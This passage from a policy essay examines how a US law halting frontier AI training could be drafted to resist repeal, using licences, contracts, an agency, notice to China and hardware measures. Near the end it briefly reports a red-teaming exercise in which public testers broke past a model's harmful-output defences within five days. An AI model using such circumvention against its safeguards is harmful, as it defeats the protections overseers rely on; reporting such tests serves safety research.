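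Iran's programme shows why the clause requires destruction. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran put about 13,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium, into storage. After the United States left the agreement, Iran built its enrichment back up, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade. But the unfinished reactor whose core it had filled with concrete never ran. Visible destruction can still mislead. North Korea blew up its main reactor's cooling tower on camera in 2008, then restarted the reactor in 2013, cooling it with water from a nearby river.

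Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or governments could move important clusters to third countries that would seize them if the owner abandoned the halt. A country that left would then suffer severe losses. But a rival could also use these measures as a weapon in a dispute unrelated to AI, and a hacker might gain control of the switches before either government used them.

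### People who would lose by repeal

Licences, contracts, jobs and legal rights can turn people into defenders of a halt, as pensions did for Social Security. A licence might read:

> "The Agency may license companies to sell AI systems trained before the halt. A licence protects its holder from new competitors and ends when the prohibition ends."

A licence holder loses its protection from competitors if Congress repeals the halt. New York's taxi licences also limited competition, and at their peak in 2014 they sold for over $1 million each. Their prices collapsed after ride-hailing apps began offering much the same service without them. Foreign AI systems might likewise reduce the value of American AI licences. The largest developers may also value freedom to race more than protection from competitors, so the most reliable defenders of the halt would be companies that could never have raced.

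Contracts can put a price on repeal, since the Winstar case showed that Congress may have to pay for breaking one:

> "The Agency shall sign ten-year contracts with companies that switch data centres to permitted work. If the United States ends this prohibition while China is complying, it shall pay the balance of each contract at once. A company that resumes covered training within five years must return the money."

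Without the last sentence, companies could collect the payment and then race, so the contract would give them a reason to lobby for repeal. If the contracts are worth $5 billion a year and have eight years left, repeal costs $40 billion. That is far more than the first British aid cut saved, but a government that expected a decisive lead in AI might still be willing to pay it.

Since 1985 the American government has paid farmers under contracts of 10 to 15 years to keep land out of production. In 2022, when the war in Ukraine threatened food supplies, it let some of them leave early without repaying anything. As with Schelling's house buyer, a commitment to a third person binds only as far as that person wants to enforce it.

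Researchers could also be defenders. Scher and colleagues mention a centre founded in 1994 to employ Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year. But it would also keep the teams together, so work could resume faster.

A standing agency gives the halt a professional staff with a reason to defend it:

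> "Five commissioners shall run the Agency for staggered terms of seven years. If a post is vacant, the senior career official shall fill it."

The second sentence stops a president from disabling the Agency by appointing nobody. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 and tried to protect it by funding it through the central bank. In 2025, while the law that created it remained in force, the bureau's acting director told the staff to stop most of their work, and Congress cut the limit on its funding by nearly half through budget reconciliation.

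Private lawsuits are a partial answer when officials stop enforcing a law:

> "Any person may sue to stop covered training, or to make an official carry out a duty under this Act. A person who proves a violation receives a fifth of the fine."

American federal courts generally hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, and a general fear of AI probably wouldn't qualify. Offering private plaintiffs a share of the fine gives them a stake in the case. The False Claims Act, which lets private people sue those who defraud the government, pays them up to 30% of what the government recovers, and the Supreme Court has accepted that share as grounds to sue. A suit that only seeks to make an official act would be harder to bring. Repealing the law would also end the lawsuits, and judges might refuse to second-guess a president about what China was doing.

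### Telling the other state

The compact requires each governor to notify all the others when a state joins or leaves, according to the copy on PocketLaw. A halt law could make the wider limit wait for a similar message, which would also help to turn a domestic rule into an international promise:

> "The limit on covered training takes effect only after the President has declared to China in writing: 'The United States will keep this prohibition while China keeps its own, and will give six months' notice before ending it.'"

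If a later Congress then deleted the notice clause, the United States would break its word to China as well as change its own law, which would do some harm to its reputation. The clause also lets a president keep the limit from starting by refusing to sign. Congress might not be able to order him to sign, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that Congress couldn't make the State Department contradict the president about who governs Jerusalem.

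### Three drafts, three events

The devices work differently in combination, so it helps to follow three complete drafts through the same events.

- The bare draft prohibits covered training "beginning on the day the President certifies that China is enforcing the same prohibition".
- The waiver draft prohibits it from 1 January 2028, ends the prohibition if anyone in China carries out such training, and lets the president waive it for national security.
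- The hardened draft combines the sample clauses above.

Assume Congress takes two months to pass a repeal and China learns of it when the bill appears. China again needs nine months to restart. American companies need one month under the first two drafts. Under the hardened draft they need six, because they have removed their high-speed links.

| Event | Bare draft | Waiver draft | Hardened draft |
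|---|---|---|---|
| China halts | President certifies, with no deadline | Already in force | Starts 30 days after both Acts pass and the president has notified China |
| China may be cheating | Congress must repeal, 2 months or more | President waives in a day | Agency reports within a month, restart takes 6 more |
| New government wants out | 60 senators, US 7 months ahead | One signature, US 8 months ahead | 60 senators, China 5 months ahead |

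If China halts, the bare draft requires the most from the president and gives him no reason to act. He can say that he is still studying the evidence, and China will have stopped alone. Under the waiver draft, nobody has to do anything, and the United States has been bearing the costs since 2028. Under the hardened draft, the president has to send one letter. Companies then have 180 days to change their hardware, and the government starts paying for the contracts.

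Suppose satellite images then show an unexplained data centre in western China. The bare draft has no clause on ending the prohibition, so lifting it takes a new law. If 41 senators doubt the evidence, they can block that law, and American companies must stay halted even if China is cheating. The waiver draft makes the halt too easy to end. A president can lift it on the day the images appear, without penalty, and nothing restores it if the building turns out to be a warehouse.

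Under the hardened draft, the Agency asks for access and publishes its finding within a month. If inspectors find nothing, the halt continues. If they find a training run, or China refuses to let them in, the president can suspend the prohibition without the six months' notice required only while China is complying. But companies still need six months to rebuild. If China had been training for three months before anyone noticed, it would be ten months ahead when the companies restarted.

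If a new government wants to leave the halt while China is complying, the bare draft is surprisingly strong because only Congress can end it. If the government has the votes, companies prepare while the bill is passing and start the halted work as soon as it becomes law, seven months before China can. Under the waiver draft, the president can end the halt by signing one document, which gives companies an eight-month head start.

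Under the hardened draft, the United States would need 14 months to abandon the pledge and restart: two for the vote, six for notice and six for rebuilding. China could restart five months sooner, so leaving would put the United States behind. If Congress deleted the notice clause, the delay would fall to eight months and the United States would restart one month before China. It would still have broken its declaration to China and would owe $40 billion on the contracts. Most of the remaining protection would come from the need to rebuild hardware.

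### The dangers of a law that is hard to leave

Each provision that makes a halt harder to leave gives legislators another reason to vote against the bill. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda, The Standard reports. But the Trump administration has ruled out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models. A bill with such provisions would need Republican votes to get past the filibuster, and many more to override a veto.

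Making the wider limit conditional on China would help win those votes, because it answers the objection that America would be stopping alone. Contracts could also help by bringing money to the districts that lose data centre business. Hardware changes and visits by Chinese inspectors would lose votes, but sponsors could reduce the loss by having both begin only when China starts the same work on its own clusters.

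The ten-month lag in the example shows how a halt law can trap a state whose rival has cheated. A short deadline for the Agency's finding would reduce that danger, as would dropping the notice period after a breach. Destroying hardware increases it. Congress could let companies keep a fifth of their clusters intact under seal, ready to restart one month after a suspension. China's lead would then be five months instead of ten, though the Americans would have fewer chips. The same reserve would also help a government that wanted to break its promise. If it repealed the law and the notice clause together, it could restart after three months and be six months ahead of China. Drafters therefore have to weigh the risk of trapping a state whose rival cheats against the risk of making the pledge easier to break.

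A third country could cause the same problem. The sample clause names only China, so the United States would stay bound if another state began training large models. Allowing any country's training to end the halt would repeat the flaw in the 1992 clause, but Congress could name further countries as they became capable of racing. Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because of states outside the agreement, and would leave it out if none of them had a realistic chance of catching up.

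A halt might also continue after researchers had learned how to build advanced AI safely. Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend it by two years or end it. Finke acknowledges that with any fixed limit, developers who expect the halt to end will spend the final years preparing. The MIRI draft has no end date. It requires a review every three years, and the restrictions continue unless the leading members agree to change them. That default protects the halt better but makes it more likely to continue after the reasons for it no longer apply.

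If a halt ends when AI becomes safe rather than on a fixed date, someone has to test whether AI is safe. Finke describes an attempt to build a system that would resist producing harmful output. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody got past its defences on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If Congress had tied the end of a halt to the first result, the halt would have ended too early.

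The defenders the law creates make this last danger worse. Inspectors, licence holders and companies with contracts would all lose money if the halt ended, so they would have a strong reason to doubt evidence of safety even if the halt was no longer needed. Congress could have the contracts and licences expire at a scheduled review, so that their holders had less to lose by ending the halt then. But a government that wanted to race would also wait for the review, when leaving the pledge would meet the least resistance.
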